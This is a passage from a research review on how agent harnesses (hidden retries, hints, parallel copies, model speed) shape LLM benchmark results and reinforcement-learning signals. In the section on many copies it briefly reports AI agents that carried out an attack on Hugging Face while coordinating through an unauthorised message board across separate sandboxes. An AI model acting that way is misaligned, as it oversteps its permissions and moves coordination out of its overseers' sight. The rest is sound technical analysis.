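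The researchers then replaced Qwen with two other models and kept the harness the same. An 8-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 completed 68.81% of the tasks and Ornith 1.5 completed 49.54%, though both had failed most of them without a harness. Much of what the harness supplied was therefore not specific to Qwen. Having weights similar to Qwen's didn't guarantee a similar benefit, since Ornith, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, benefited less than Gemma, which comes from a different family.

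This is a small test, with one benchmark and models of similar size, and Qiu and colleagues describe their systems as minimal cases. Besides mechanics, the harness gave the small models some of the strategy of a much stronger model, which had studied the failures and written code rules for avoiding them. Harnesses also don't always help. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the first version of one harness cut Gemma's score from about 0.41 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Revisions eventually raised it to about 0.59.

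*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to web-browsing tasks from WebArena-Verified. Its optimiser turns recurring decisions, such as when to retry or stop, into code, and leaves the model to interpret what is on the page. With this harness, success rates stayed between 44.7% and 45.3% for models ranging from 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. In an ordinary harness, where the model decides on each tool call itself, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was 6.7%. The code made up for nearly all of the small model's disadvantage. But a model with 30 times as many parameters did no better inside this harness, possibly because the fixed code left it little room to use its greater ability.

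### Where a strong model gains little

Brilliantov and colleagues tested which parts of an elaborate harness still help a strong model. Systems for machine-learning engineering often combine a model with search trees, memory stores and teams of specialised agents. The researchers added such components one at a time while holding the model, hardware and time limit fixed.

Access to a coding environment had by far the largest effect. Without it, the model received a description of the task and wrote a whole program as text, and the harness ran the program and sent back any error message. With it, the model could inspect the data, run commands and debug its own code. The strongest models and some weaker ones improved greatly.

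Once the model had this environment, no other addition produced a significant gain. Four ways of searching through possible solutions, including best-of-N, showed no reliable difference in performance. When the agent was encouraged to delegate work to subagents, its medal rate fell from 55.7% to 45.2%, though this could be due to chance. Allowing three parallel copies to message each other lowered the rate to 33.3%, with a confidence interval entirely below the single agent's. These copies had only a messaging tool and some instructions, so a model trained to direct copies of itself might still do better.

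The researchers also compared four published harnesses with their plain agent, which runs in one long session with a few tools and a short prompt to continue whenever the model stops. With GLM 5.2, the plain agent won medals in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the published systems. The exception was a smaller model, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which did somewhat better on average in a published harness called MLEvolve, though the confidence intervals overlap. The strong models may have needed so little help because they already did roughly what a search tree is meant to enforce. In the records of their runs, they tried a range of techniques early on and concentrated on improving their results later.

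Brilliantov and colleagues designed the plain agent themselves and acknowledge that they may have tuned it more carefully than the systems they compared it with. Many of the confidence intervals are wide, so they could have missed a modest benefit from the extra components. The systems also had equal time but different costs. The plain agent resends its whole history on every turn, and its model calls cost about $12 per run, compared with about $2 for one of the published harnesses. That harness would look better in a comparison at equal cost, although the hardware cost more than the model calls in either case.

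Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that even a very strong model can gain a great deal from a change of harness, so a model's strength alone doesn't determine how much a harness helps it. GLM 5.2 could plan its own search but could not run a program through a chat interface. Similarly, Astra could write itself notes but could not recover reasoning that the harness had discarded.

### What determines speed, and when it matters

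A model's speed depends partly on its size. For the models they tested, Brown and colleagues approximate the number of arithmetic operations needed to process one token (a word or part of a word) as

2 × (N + 2LdC)

where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, d the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and C the length of the text so far. When the text is short, N dominates, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about nine times as much arithmetic per token as one with 8 billion.

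How long the arithmetic takes depends on the chips and on how the operator runs them. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) notes that some providers offer a single model in different speed modes, and that specialised hardware makes the time a task takes depend even less on its difficulty. *Beyond Scaling* (2026), which compared models in competitive games, attributes GLM-4.6's strong real-time results partly to highly optimised serving. Operators can also process many requests together, which increases the hardware's total output without making any one reply arrive sooner. A company that can run many copies of a model may therefore still be unable to make a single copy fast.

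On most benchmarks, a slow model isn't penalized because the task waits for it. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, built 100 small games that keep running while the model decides what to do. In one, the agent has to type a code by clicking on keys that keep moving. The researchers also slowed the games while leaving the model's speed unchanged, which is roughly equivalent to running the model on faster hardware. With its reasoning effort set to extra high, Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% when they ran four times slower, 48% at 16 times slower and 57% at 64 times slower. It passed 75% when the games paused for each decision.

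Thinking longer made little difference to Astra's results unless the game was paused. At normal speed, Astra passed 8% of the games with low effort and 9% with extra-high effort. With the game paused, it passed 58% and 75%. One author played 20 of the games without having seen them before and passed nine. Aggarwal and Welleck designed the games to penalize delay, and had other agents check for ways to avoid acting in real time. The results therefore show that speed can decide an outcome, but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

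Astra could recover some of this loss by writing code. When the researchers let it run programs that took screenshots and clicked for it, its pass rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. With the same permission, GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper and weaker model, rose only from 1% to 5%. This is a model-invoked advantage like the one in Huang and Xiao's StarCraft experiment, and a stronger model gains more from it. When the harness already contains the useful code, as in the study by Li and colleagues, the weaker model has more to gain.

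Speed can also reverse the ranking of two models. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which took about half a second. The models played six types of game, including versions of Mario, Snake and Tetris, and their progress was scored from 0 to 100. When the games paused during each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. The two models have different weights, but GPT-6.1-sol's own score was also lower in every type of game when the game kept running than when it paused.

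Speed alone was not enough to play well. No model in the study averaged more than 16.62 in the running games, and several that answered in under half a second scored below 5. Pan and colleagues then had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for it. The instructions raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19, with no change to its weights and no help from GPT-6.1-sol during play. Working between games let the slower model contribute its better judgement without having to meet the time limit.

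In competition, a slow model also gives its opponents an advantage. *ROAR* (2026) tested agents in a multiplayer shooting game and found that real-time play lowered every model's average score. But two small models, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-4 E4B, kept or slightly improved their scores in settings with opponents, despite being weaker in turn-based play. They may have gained simply because their rivals shot and dodged too late.

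### Many copies in practice

Large projects show these advantages outside benchmarks, though without a controlled comparison. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using copies of Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into Rust. He estimated that a small team of engineers would need a year to translate its 535,496 lines of code. The translation took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows. In the main phase, 64 copies of the model worked at once, and at its peak the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

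In each workflow, one copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for mistakes in it without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and the workflow then applied their corrections. Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks that did not depend on the programming language. This gave the harness a good way to recognise correct work, which the MATH experiment lacked.

Much of the strategy came from Sumner. He decided to translate everything at once, spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to map one language onto the other, and tried the method on three files before starting on the remaining 1,445. He also watched the workflows and changed them when they went wrong. Within two minutes of the start of the first full run, copies of Claude that shared a working directory were disrupting each other's work with version-control commands, so he changed the workflow to forbid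 those commands.

Running so many copies almost certainly saved time, since one copy could hardly have written and reviewed that much code in 11 days. It is less clear whether the copies produced a better result than one agent working for longer would have, because nobody tried that. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and successful projects are more likely to be written up than failures.

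Agents can also coordinate when the harness gives them no way to do so. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had worked together through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a post of the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used it, all in separate sandboxes.

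### The size of an advantage and the need for it

These comparisons measure how much a given model gains from a resource. None includes a comparable model trained without that resource, so they can't show whether training made the model need it.

On ARC-AGI-3, Astra at maximum effort scored 35.9 points lower under the Standard harness than under the Provider Adapter harness. OpenAI says its models train with their private reasoning retained and long conversations summarised, much as the Provider Adapter harness does. Astra may therefore have come to depend on these features during training. But any player would probably do worse after losing its earlier reasoning, however it was trained. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without these features and test it under both harnesses.

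The speed experiments have the opposite problem, because the agent may lack practice at acting in real time. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out that language-model agents train on tasks in which nothing changes until they act. The paper's agents, which trained against a running clock, earned on average 33% more reward than the strongest alternative on their training tasks and 55% more on a new one. Some of the performance Astra lost at normal speed may therefore reflect a lack of such training, and slowing the game can't distinguish this from a hardware limit.

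## How a harness's advantages shape the learning signal

The mathematics of reinforcement learning determines which of a harness's benefits a weight update can respond to, so it helps show when training could make a model need its harness. Much of the argument is arithmetic that no experiment has checked. Figures without a named source are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

### Only differences between rollouts teach

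Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to raise the average reward, J. The direction of the adjustment is the policy gradient, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives. In a simple form it is

∇J = E[(R − b) ∇ log π(τ)]

where R is the reward for rollout τ, π(τ) is the probability that the model produces that rollout, and E means the average over rollouts. The term ∇ log π(τ) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the rollout more likely. The baseline b is a reference level. Rollouts that earn more than b become more likely, and those that earn less become less likely.

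The choice of b doesn't change the average direction of the update. The probabilities of all possible rollouts sum to one, so ∇ log π(τ) averages to zero, and multiplying it by a constant b keeps that average at zero. GRPO uses the group's average reward as b. That average includes the reward it is subtracted from, but Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this only multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G in a group of G rollouts.

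Now suppose that a harness adds the same amount c to every reward in the group. The average, r̄, also rises by c, and rollout i receives

A_i = (r_i + c) − (r̄ + c) = r_i − r̄

which is what it would have received without the harness's help. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, make the corresponding point about the best possible policy: adding a constant to every reward raises the return but changes no decision. In the search experiment of Zhang and colleagues, for example, a correct answer earned 1 and proper formatting earned 0.1. If the harness had repaired the format of every answer, every rollout would have earned the 0.1, and the model would have had no reason to learn the format.

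A model-invoked advantage is different because some rollouts use it and others don't. Suppose that four rollouts in a group of eight search in parallel and three of them succeed, while the other four search one query at a time and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.5. The parallel rollouts score +0.25 on average and the serial ones −0.25, so the update makes parallel search more likely even though the reward never mentions it. More generally, if the model uses a tool in a fraction u of its rollouts, succeeds with probability q₁ when it does and q₀ when it doesn't, the push towards using the tool is proportional to

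u(1 − u)(q₁ − q₀)

The push is zero if the tool makes no difference, or if the model never uses it or always does. At u = 0.02 the push is about a thirteenth of its size at u = 0.5, so the model may take a long time to learn to use a helpful tool that it rarely tries.

The search experiment fits this account. Under the prompt used in training, the share of turns with parallel searches rose from 63% to 91%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to parallel rollouts being correct more often. To check, they trained one model to search in parallel and another to search serially, each with a budget of about 25 searches. The parallel model answered 51.3% of 150 questions correctly and the serial one 47.3%. This six-question difference could easily be chance, although the gap was 11.4 points on medium-difficulty questions. Training involved about 100,000 rollouts, enough for a small difference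 in success to add up.

### What retries do to the reward

Retries don't add a constant. They raise the success rate by different amounts for different tasks. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. A harness that always recognises a success therefore achieves

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The derivative of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show that, on any one task, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by that factor. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) explains that an attempt matters only if the other k − 1 attempts fail, so the factor shrinks as the model improves.

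With k = 8, the factor is 3.83 when p is 0.1 and 0.0625 when p is 0.5. It falls below 1, its value for a single attempt, once p exceeds about 0.26. Retries therefore increase the reward for improving on hard tasks and reduce it for easier ones.

The table applies this to a harness that makes up to eight attempts inside each rollout, stopping at the first success. The trainer gives the whole series a single reward, 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if all eight fail. The last two columns show how often a GRPO group of 16 rollouts is "silent", meaning that every reward is the same and the group provides nothing to learn from. Bay and Yearick give the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the group size. The last column uses pass@8 in place of p.

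| Success per attempt (p) | Success within eight attempts | Factor | Silent groups, one attempt | Silent groups, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 7.46 | 85% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 5.59 | 44% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 3.83 | 19% | about 0% |
| 0.3 | 94.2% | 0.66 | 0.3% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.0625 | about 0% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 99.9997% | 0.0001 | 3% | about 100% |

On hard tasks, hidden retries help the model learn. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would usually fail all 16 rollouts in a group, but with eight attempts per rollout, most groups contain a success. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses hints for the same purpose, and gives one only when a sample of rollouts on the task all earn the same reward. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) shows that a simple version of GRPO learns most from tasks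 that the model solves half the time. With eight hidden attempts per rollout, it would learn most from tasks that the model solves about 8% of the time in a single attempt.

Since the factor is never negative, lowering the single-attempt success rate on one task can't raise the success rate with retries on that task. But all tasks share the same model weights, and Barakat and colleagues show that training for success with retries can therefore lower average single-attempt success. Suppose an update raises p by one point on a task where it is 0.1 and lowers it by three points on a task where it is 0.5. Average pass@1 falls by one point, but average pass@8 rises by about 1.8 points because the factor is 61 times larger for the harder task. Some experiments that train on pass@k have found such losses, while others have not.

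Both assumptions behind the formula are optimistic. Attempts on real tasks often fail for the same reason, and a harness may be unable to tell which attempt succeeded. The model may also have information about why its last attempt failed. Mu and colleagues count every call to the model, including calls for a retry, as a decision, and treat the remaining budget as part of the model's situation. If the model's input shows that seven attempts remain, it could learn to use the next one as an experiment, which would be a skill in using retries on top of the benefit of having them.

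### When the harness succeeds too often

The row for p = 0.5 shows how an advantage could stop a model from improving. With eight hidden attempts, the model succeeds on 99.6% of rollouts, so about 94% of its GRPO groups are all correct and provide no learning signal. If an engineer later removes the retries, the model's success rate drops to 50%. A model trained with one attempt per rollout would have had both successes and failures in almost every group, so it could have kept learning.

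*RSPO* (2025) describes the same effect in training that rewards pass@k directly. If a model succeeds half the time and has ten attempts, it fails all ten less than once in a thousand times. The paper concludes that raising the success rate further is redundant, which is correct if the model will always have ten attempts.

Improvement would slow gradually, since 39% of groups already give no learning signal at p = 0.3 and the remaining 6% at p = 0.5 still provide some. The strength of that signal depends on the method. The full version of GRPO divides each score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. Bay and Yearick show that for rewards of 0 or 1, the update is then the difference between the average gradients of correct and incorrect rollouts, multiplied by σ. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which makes the multiplier σ². A group with 15 successes and one failure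 has a σ of 0.24 and a σ² of 0.06, so the full version's update from that group is about four times as large.

Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which all rollouts succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until it finds both a success and a failure. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 rollouts on average, where p is the success rate. That is three rollouts at a success rate of 50%, but about 256 at 99.6%. DAPO could therefore keep the model learning, but it would require a lot of computation.

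A fixed baseline would ensure that every group produces an update. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, gave each correct answer +1 and each wrong one −1, whatever the rest of the group did. On a set of school maths problems, with groups of four, this raised accuracy to 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for a group-average method. But a fixed baseline wouldn't solve the problem of hidden retries, because changing the baseline doesn't change the average gradient. The push towards a higher p would still be a sixteenth of its single-attempt strength, and most of the updates from all-correct groups would cancel out.

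The same study suggests that in ordinary training, groups gave no learning signal more often because they were all wrong than because they were all correct. In one logged run with groups of four, 69% of groups gave no signal, and nearly four-fifths of those were all wrong. Adding hidden retries to such a run would probably help at first. As the model improved, the risk of losing the signal to all-correct groups would grow, unless the trainers reduced the number of attempts or moved on to harder tasks.

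### Charging for attempts

Hidden retries remove the pressure to improve because a success on the eighth attempt earns as much as one on the first. Charging for each attempt restores some of it. The harness makes attempt j only if the previous j − 1 have failed, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(j−1). Adding these up for all k attempts gives the expected number:

expected attempts = (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p

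With k = 8, a model at p = 0.5 makes 1.99 attempts on average and a model at p = 0.8 makes 1.25. If each attempt carries a penalty c, the expected reward is pass@k minus c times the expected number of attempts. At p = 0.5, this reward rises with p at a rate of 0.0625 + 3.86c. A penalty of 0.1 therefore increases the rate from 0.0625 to 0.45 at p = 0.5, and from 0.0001 to 0.16 at p = 0.8.

Real prices may be too low to have this effect. When Brown and colleagues ran models on SWE-bench Lite, an attempt cost 0.72 cents with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and 17 cents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a solved problem is worth one dollar, these costs give values of 0.09 and 0.72 at p = 0.5. There would be little incentive to improve the cheaper model, which makes economic sense as long as another attempt costs less than a cent.

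Under the full version of GRPO, even a small penalty per attempt could have a large effect. When every rollout in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of the number of attempts each rollout used. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ, cancels the size of the penalty, so the scores are as large as those that separate success from failure in other groups.

If the model decides for itself whether to retry, a high penalty per retry can teach it to abandon the hard tasks on which retries are most useful for learning. Another attempt adds p to the chance of success and subtracts a penalty c from the reward, so it raises the expected reward only when p is greater than c. With a penalty of 0.1, a model that succeeds 5% of the time gets a higher expected reward by giving up.

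### Testing the mechanics-before-strategy argument

The argument's first premise, that training rewards winning, holds for most of these agents, but the reward depends on the combined result of the model and its harness. When the harness already raises a 50% success rate to 99.6%, improving the model can add little reward.

The second premise is that a small mechanical improvement raises reward immediately, while a new strategy raises it only once complete. This doesn't apply to harness-imposed retries, which give the model no mechanical skill to improve. Retries can even help the model discover a strategy. If a new approach works once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 rollouts with one attempt each includes a success 15% of the time. With eight attempts per rollout, that rises to 72%.

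Retries make it harder for a better strategy to replace one that already works. Suppose the model has a crude method that succeeds half the time and could learn one that succeeds 80% of the time. The better method's success rate is 30 percentage points higher with a single attempt, but only 0.4 points higher with eight hidden attempts. The harness has made the crude method good enough that the model may stop there, as the argument's conclusion predicts, but without first learning any mechanics.

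For model-invoked advantages, the second premise holds when the tool helps without practice. For example, the model could already send several searches at once before training, and the benefit came in the same rollout. Subagents are less likely to meet this condition. A model that divides a job badly may do worse than one working alone, as Brilliantov and colleagues' agents perhaps did when encouraged to delegate. The model then learns from the reward to avoid the tool, an outcome sometimes called serial collapse. In that case, using extra copies is itself a strategy that raises reward only when complete, and the argument's distinction between mechanics and strategy no longer holds.

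The conclusion that an agent improves its mechanics first and may stop there is therefore most plausible for a model-invoked advantage that is easy to use and brings success close to 100%. Parallel search was easy to use, but under the single training prompt, average accuracy across all the test prompts rose only from 36% to 46%, which left plenty of failures to learn from.

### Absorption, dependence and neglect

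Training can teach the model a skill that the harness makes less necessary, but only if rollouts differ in how well they show the skill and showing it better brings more reward. A penalty for each attempt meets both conditions, because rollouts that succeed on the first attempt get more reward than those that need help. Help that makes hard tasks learnable can also lead the model to learn the skill. Training can't put a second attempt into the weights, but it can make the model good enough on the first attempt not to need one.

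Most of the evidence concerns hints, which provide information rather than speed or copies but affect the success rate in a similar way. *QuestA* (2025) trained a small model on maths problems with partial solutions in the prompt. Tested without hints, the model averaged 63.26%, compared with 60.44% for one trained on the same problems without them. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) found that gradually withdrawing hints during training gave an average of 62.6, while keeping them throughout gave 60.8. The paper presents this as evidence against dependence on hints, but a mild dependence would also lower the score of the model that always had them.

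*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much of a hinted success will survive. For each correct rollout, it compares the probability that the model writes it with the hint and without. The average of the logarithm of this ratio is the reliance, ρ. If p_h is the success rate with the hint and p the rate without, then

p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ)

If ρ is 0.69, a model that succeeds 80% of the time with a hint must succeed at least 40% of the time without it. That minimum falls to 4% if ρ is 3. The bound describes a model at one moment, so it doesn't show whether training caused the model to rely on the hint.

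Neglect occurs when training leaves a skill roughly where it was because the harness has removed the reward for improving it. Examples are the model with eight hidden attempts and the model whose harness repairs its formatting. Dependence occurs when the model adopts behaviour that works only with the harness's help. For example, it might learn to submit quick guesses because a retry will follow. If it also stopped checking its work, its single-attempt ability could fall.

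Neglect can look like dependence in a test. Suppose the model with hidden retries stays at 50% on single attempts, while a comparable model trained without them reaches 80%. Cutting eight attempts to one lowers the first model's score by about 50 points and the second's by about 20. The first model therefore has resource dependence, with D at about 30, even though its single-attempt score never fell. To tell neglect from eroded skill, an experimenter also needs the unaided score from before training. The unaided score stays about the same during training under neglect, and falls if dependence has eroded the skill.

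In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair software and gave some versions hints that named the code to change. These hints raised success during training, but only 39.0% of groups of rollouts contained both successes and failures, compared with 46.5% for hints that explained a repair strategy without giving the answer. Rollouts with the hints that named the code were also 40.8% shorter than under plain GRPO, partly because the model no longer had to find the faulty code.

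| Training | Average score on three benchmarks, tested without hints |
|---|---|
| None | 31.1% |
| Near-answer hints | 32.7% |
| Plain GRPO | 35.3% |
| Strategy hints | 38.3% |

The near-answer hints mostly produced neglect. The model improved slightly on its starting point but learned much less than it could have. The strongest evidence of erosion was a drop from 31.8% to 30.4% on SWE-bench Pro, which is too small to mean much. The strategy hints led to absorption instead. Plain GRPO received twice as many training rollouts as the other methods, so the fairest comparison is between the two kinds of hint. It suggests that the effect of help depends on how much of the work it leaves for the model to do.

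### Whether the model alone is the right unit

One objection to this analysis is that nobody uses a model without a harness. Tang and colleagues call the product of their training a "model-harness pair", and the survey *Work Agents* (2026) concludes that a deployed harness must provide the interfaces and support the model has learned to use. On this view, a pair that performs well has learned what it needed to learn, and asking what the model can do without its retries is like testing a program after deleting one of its libraries.

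The objection is right when a model and its harness stay together. If a model will always have eight attempts and a reliable checker, pass@8 is the correct measure of its success, and effort spent on raising single-attempt ability from 50% to 80% would be largely wasted. Mu and colleagues strengthen the objection by showing that a policy trained to the optimum carries its harness's preferences among actions, so the harness has already influenced the weights. A language-model agent also can't be tested without any harness, so an "unaided" score is a score under a simpler harness.

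But models are often deployed without some of the help their training harness provided. A training harness can check each attempt against the hidden tests that determine the reward. If those tests are missing after deployment, the harness may still retry, but it can't reliably choose the right result. Developers also remove some help deliberately. *PATS* (2026) removes its training support before deployment, and Tang and colleagues do the same with their hints. In both cases, the designers need to know what the weights have learned.

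The objection also addresses a different question from the mechanics-before-strategy argument, which is about whether training improved the model's mechanics, its strategy or neither. Measuring how well the model and harness perform together doesn't settle that. Comparing two models under the same two harnesses can help, and it doesn't require treating either model as if it worked alone.

Tang and colleagues made such a comparison with tools and automatic reminders they had developed during training. Removing these from the model that had trained with them lowered its scores on the three benchmarks by 4.8, 7.7 and 4.7 points. A model trained with the same kind of hints but only a basic harness gained 2.0, 5.3 and 2.3 points when given the tools and reminders. Subtracting these gains from the losses, as for retries, gives D values of 2.8, 2.4 and 2.4. More than half of the average loss would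 therefore have occurred without special adaptation to the tools.

The remaining difference seems to arise because the model trained with the tools learned to use them better while keeping its ability to work without them. Under the basic harness, it scored slightly higher on all three benchmarks than the model trained without the tools. However, Tang and colleagues trained each version only once. Removing a tool also changes the instructions the model reads, so part of D could be interface dependence.

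## Training with retries, and moving the harness's work into the weights

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the chance that a model's first attempt succeeds, but often makes further attempts less useful. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems whose answers a program could check. In one run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, but fell with 256 attempts.

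The same pattern appeared across several families of models. With one or a few attempts, the trained model beat its base model, the version from before reinforcement learning. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base model caught up and then overtook it. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

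Training therefore gave the models some of the benefit of retries in a single attempt, but it also eliminated some of that benefit. The trained models almost always solved many problems that the base model had solved only sometimes. But the number of problems they never solved also grew, because they no longer solved some that the base model had solved on rare occasions. Making a trained model's output more random should bring back unusual answers, but it recovered only some of the loss.

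Training also fell far short of moving all the benefit of retries into the weights. Yue and colleagues trained models with six algorithms, and each model's single-attempt score was more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. The 256-attempt score assumes a perfect checker, so no real harness could reach it, but lucky guesses probably explain little of the gap. When the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 maths problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one sound solution to 24 of them.

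### Whether training adds new solutions

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more reliable without giving it new ways to reason. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly all those the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although this test used only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

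Several later studies find the same crossing of the two curves. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt success of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its success within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses rewards from an automatic check. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines problems that the base model solves unreliably but can still solve with repeated attempts. A harness with retries helps most on these problems, so losing the ability to solve them hurts the combined system more than single-attempt scores suggest.

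Other results show that training can also add solutions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, though the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. Restricting updates to the hardest group of problems raised the rate of success within 256 attempts above the base model's, while updates on easier problems could lower it. These results fit the arithmetic of hidden retries, which shifts the learning signal towards hard tasks, and suggest that the choice of training problems causes some of the loss.

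*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also finds that a better choice of problems often improves success with both few and many attempts. Its results for ordinary training are mixed. With 256 attempts, one 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.3 points on the 2024 AIME, a school maths competition, and gained 3.3 points on the 2025 AIME. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so each change amounts to one problem.

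Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, used reinforcement learning to train a model on competitive programming. The model solved about 73% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 57% to 59% for two earlier versions. They suggest that programming offers more varied solutions and a stronger reward signal than maths. However, Yue and colleagues had found the usual crossing on programming too, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. The amount of training might explain it, since most of the programming runs used 256 or 512 processors and allowed answers of up to 90,000 tokens.

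There are two accounts of what happens inside the model. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, treats a model as choosing among fixed strategies that it shares across problems. Let w_j be the probability of choosing strategy j and q_xj the chance that strategy j solves problem x. The model then solves x on one attempt with probability

p_x = w_1 q_x1 + w_2 q_x2 + … + w_M q_xM

Training multiplies each strategy's w_j by a factor that grows with that strategy's average success, then rescales the w_j to sum to one. If each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, any rise in average single-attempt success must lower success on at least one problem.

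For example, suppose one strategy always solves 60% of the problems, another always solves the other 40%, and the model chooses each strategy half the time. It succeeds on 50% of single attempts and on 99.9% of problems within ten attempts. If training makes it choose the first strategy 90% of the time, single-attempt success rises to 58%, but success within ten attempts falls to 86%.

Liu shows that the theorem's trade-off can vanish if one strategy works nearly as well as the specialised ones on their own problems. The theorem also assumes that every q_xj stays fixed, so under it training can change which strategy the model picks but not how well the model carries it out. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that new solutions appear because the model gets better at carrying out the steps. The chance of completing a long chain of reasoning is roughly the product of the chances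 of getting each step right. At 80% per step, a 50-step solution succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, and 256 attempts would find it less than 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds on 7.7% of first attempts. In a test with 256 attempts, this would look like a new ability even though the model had learned no new kind of step.

Both processes can happen in the same training run. Concentrating on one strategy makes the model less useful to a harness that samples many times, while improving the individual steps helps whether the harness samples once or many times.

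### Rewarding the best of several attempts

An alternative is to keep the retries and train the model to use them well. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) does this by rewarding the best answer in a set of attempts instead of the average. The paper reports that this keeps the model's answers diverse and helps it solve more problems.

The cost to single attempts is clearer in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which includes a model trained in the ordinary way. These scores each average two sets of results:

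| Training | One attempt | Several attempts | Gain from retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for single attempts | 63.7 | 78.9 | 15.2 |
| Reward for the best of several | 63.0 | 80.0 | 17.0 |
| Best of several, then single attempts | 64.4 | 80.7 | 16.3 |

Testing the second model on one attempt removes the retries it trained with, and the first model serves as the control. Having several attempts instead of one raised the second model's score by 17.0 points and the first model's by 15.2, so the resource dependence, D, is 1.8 points. More than half of this comes from better use of retries, since the second model scored 1.1 points higher than the first with several attempts and 0.7 points lower with one. A further stage of ordinary training more than made up the 0.7-point loss.

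If training with retries made the model dependent on them, the dependence was small and easy to reverse. These differences may also be within the variation between training runs. The third model had an extra stage of training, which could explain its lead. However, the paper suggests that the first stage helped the model escape a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. The attempts in this experiment were independent answers to a question, so the result may not apply to an agent that reads an error message and tries again.

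### Training the whole pipeline

The competitive-programming study comes closer to that case. Zhang, Guo and colleagues built a harness in which up to 16 copies of a model work on a problem separately. Each copy writes a program, checks it eight times by reasoning about it, and revises it if any check finds a fault, for up to 16 rounds. The harness has no access to the official tests, so it relies on the model's own checks and submits the program that passed the most.

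The full harness raised the score of a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model from about 34% on single attempts to 61%, using an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem. With about 160,000 tokens, one copy that kept revising its program reached 49%, compared with 45% for several copies that each wrote one program. The several copies took less time, though, because they could run simultaneously.

The researchers trained one version of the model to check programs and then, in a separate stage, to write them. They trained a second version to write, check and revise programs within the same sequence of rounds that the harness uses.

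| Training | One attempt | Full harness | Gain from harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking and writing in separate stages | 38% | 60% | 22 points |
| All steps together | 34% | 61% | 27 points |

The same subtraction as before gives a D of about five points. Most of it comes from the jointly trained model's lower score on single attempts. Its one-point lead with the full harness means little on 456 problems. The jointly trained model is therefore about as good with its harness and worse without it, which is what we would expect if joint training made it rely on the harness.

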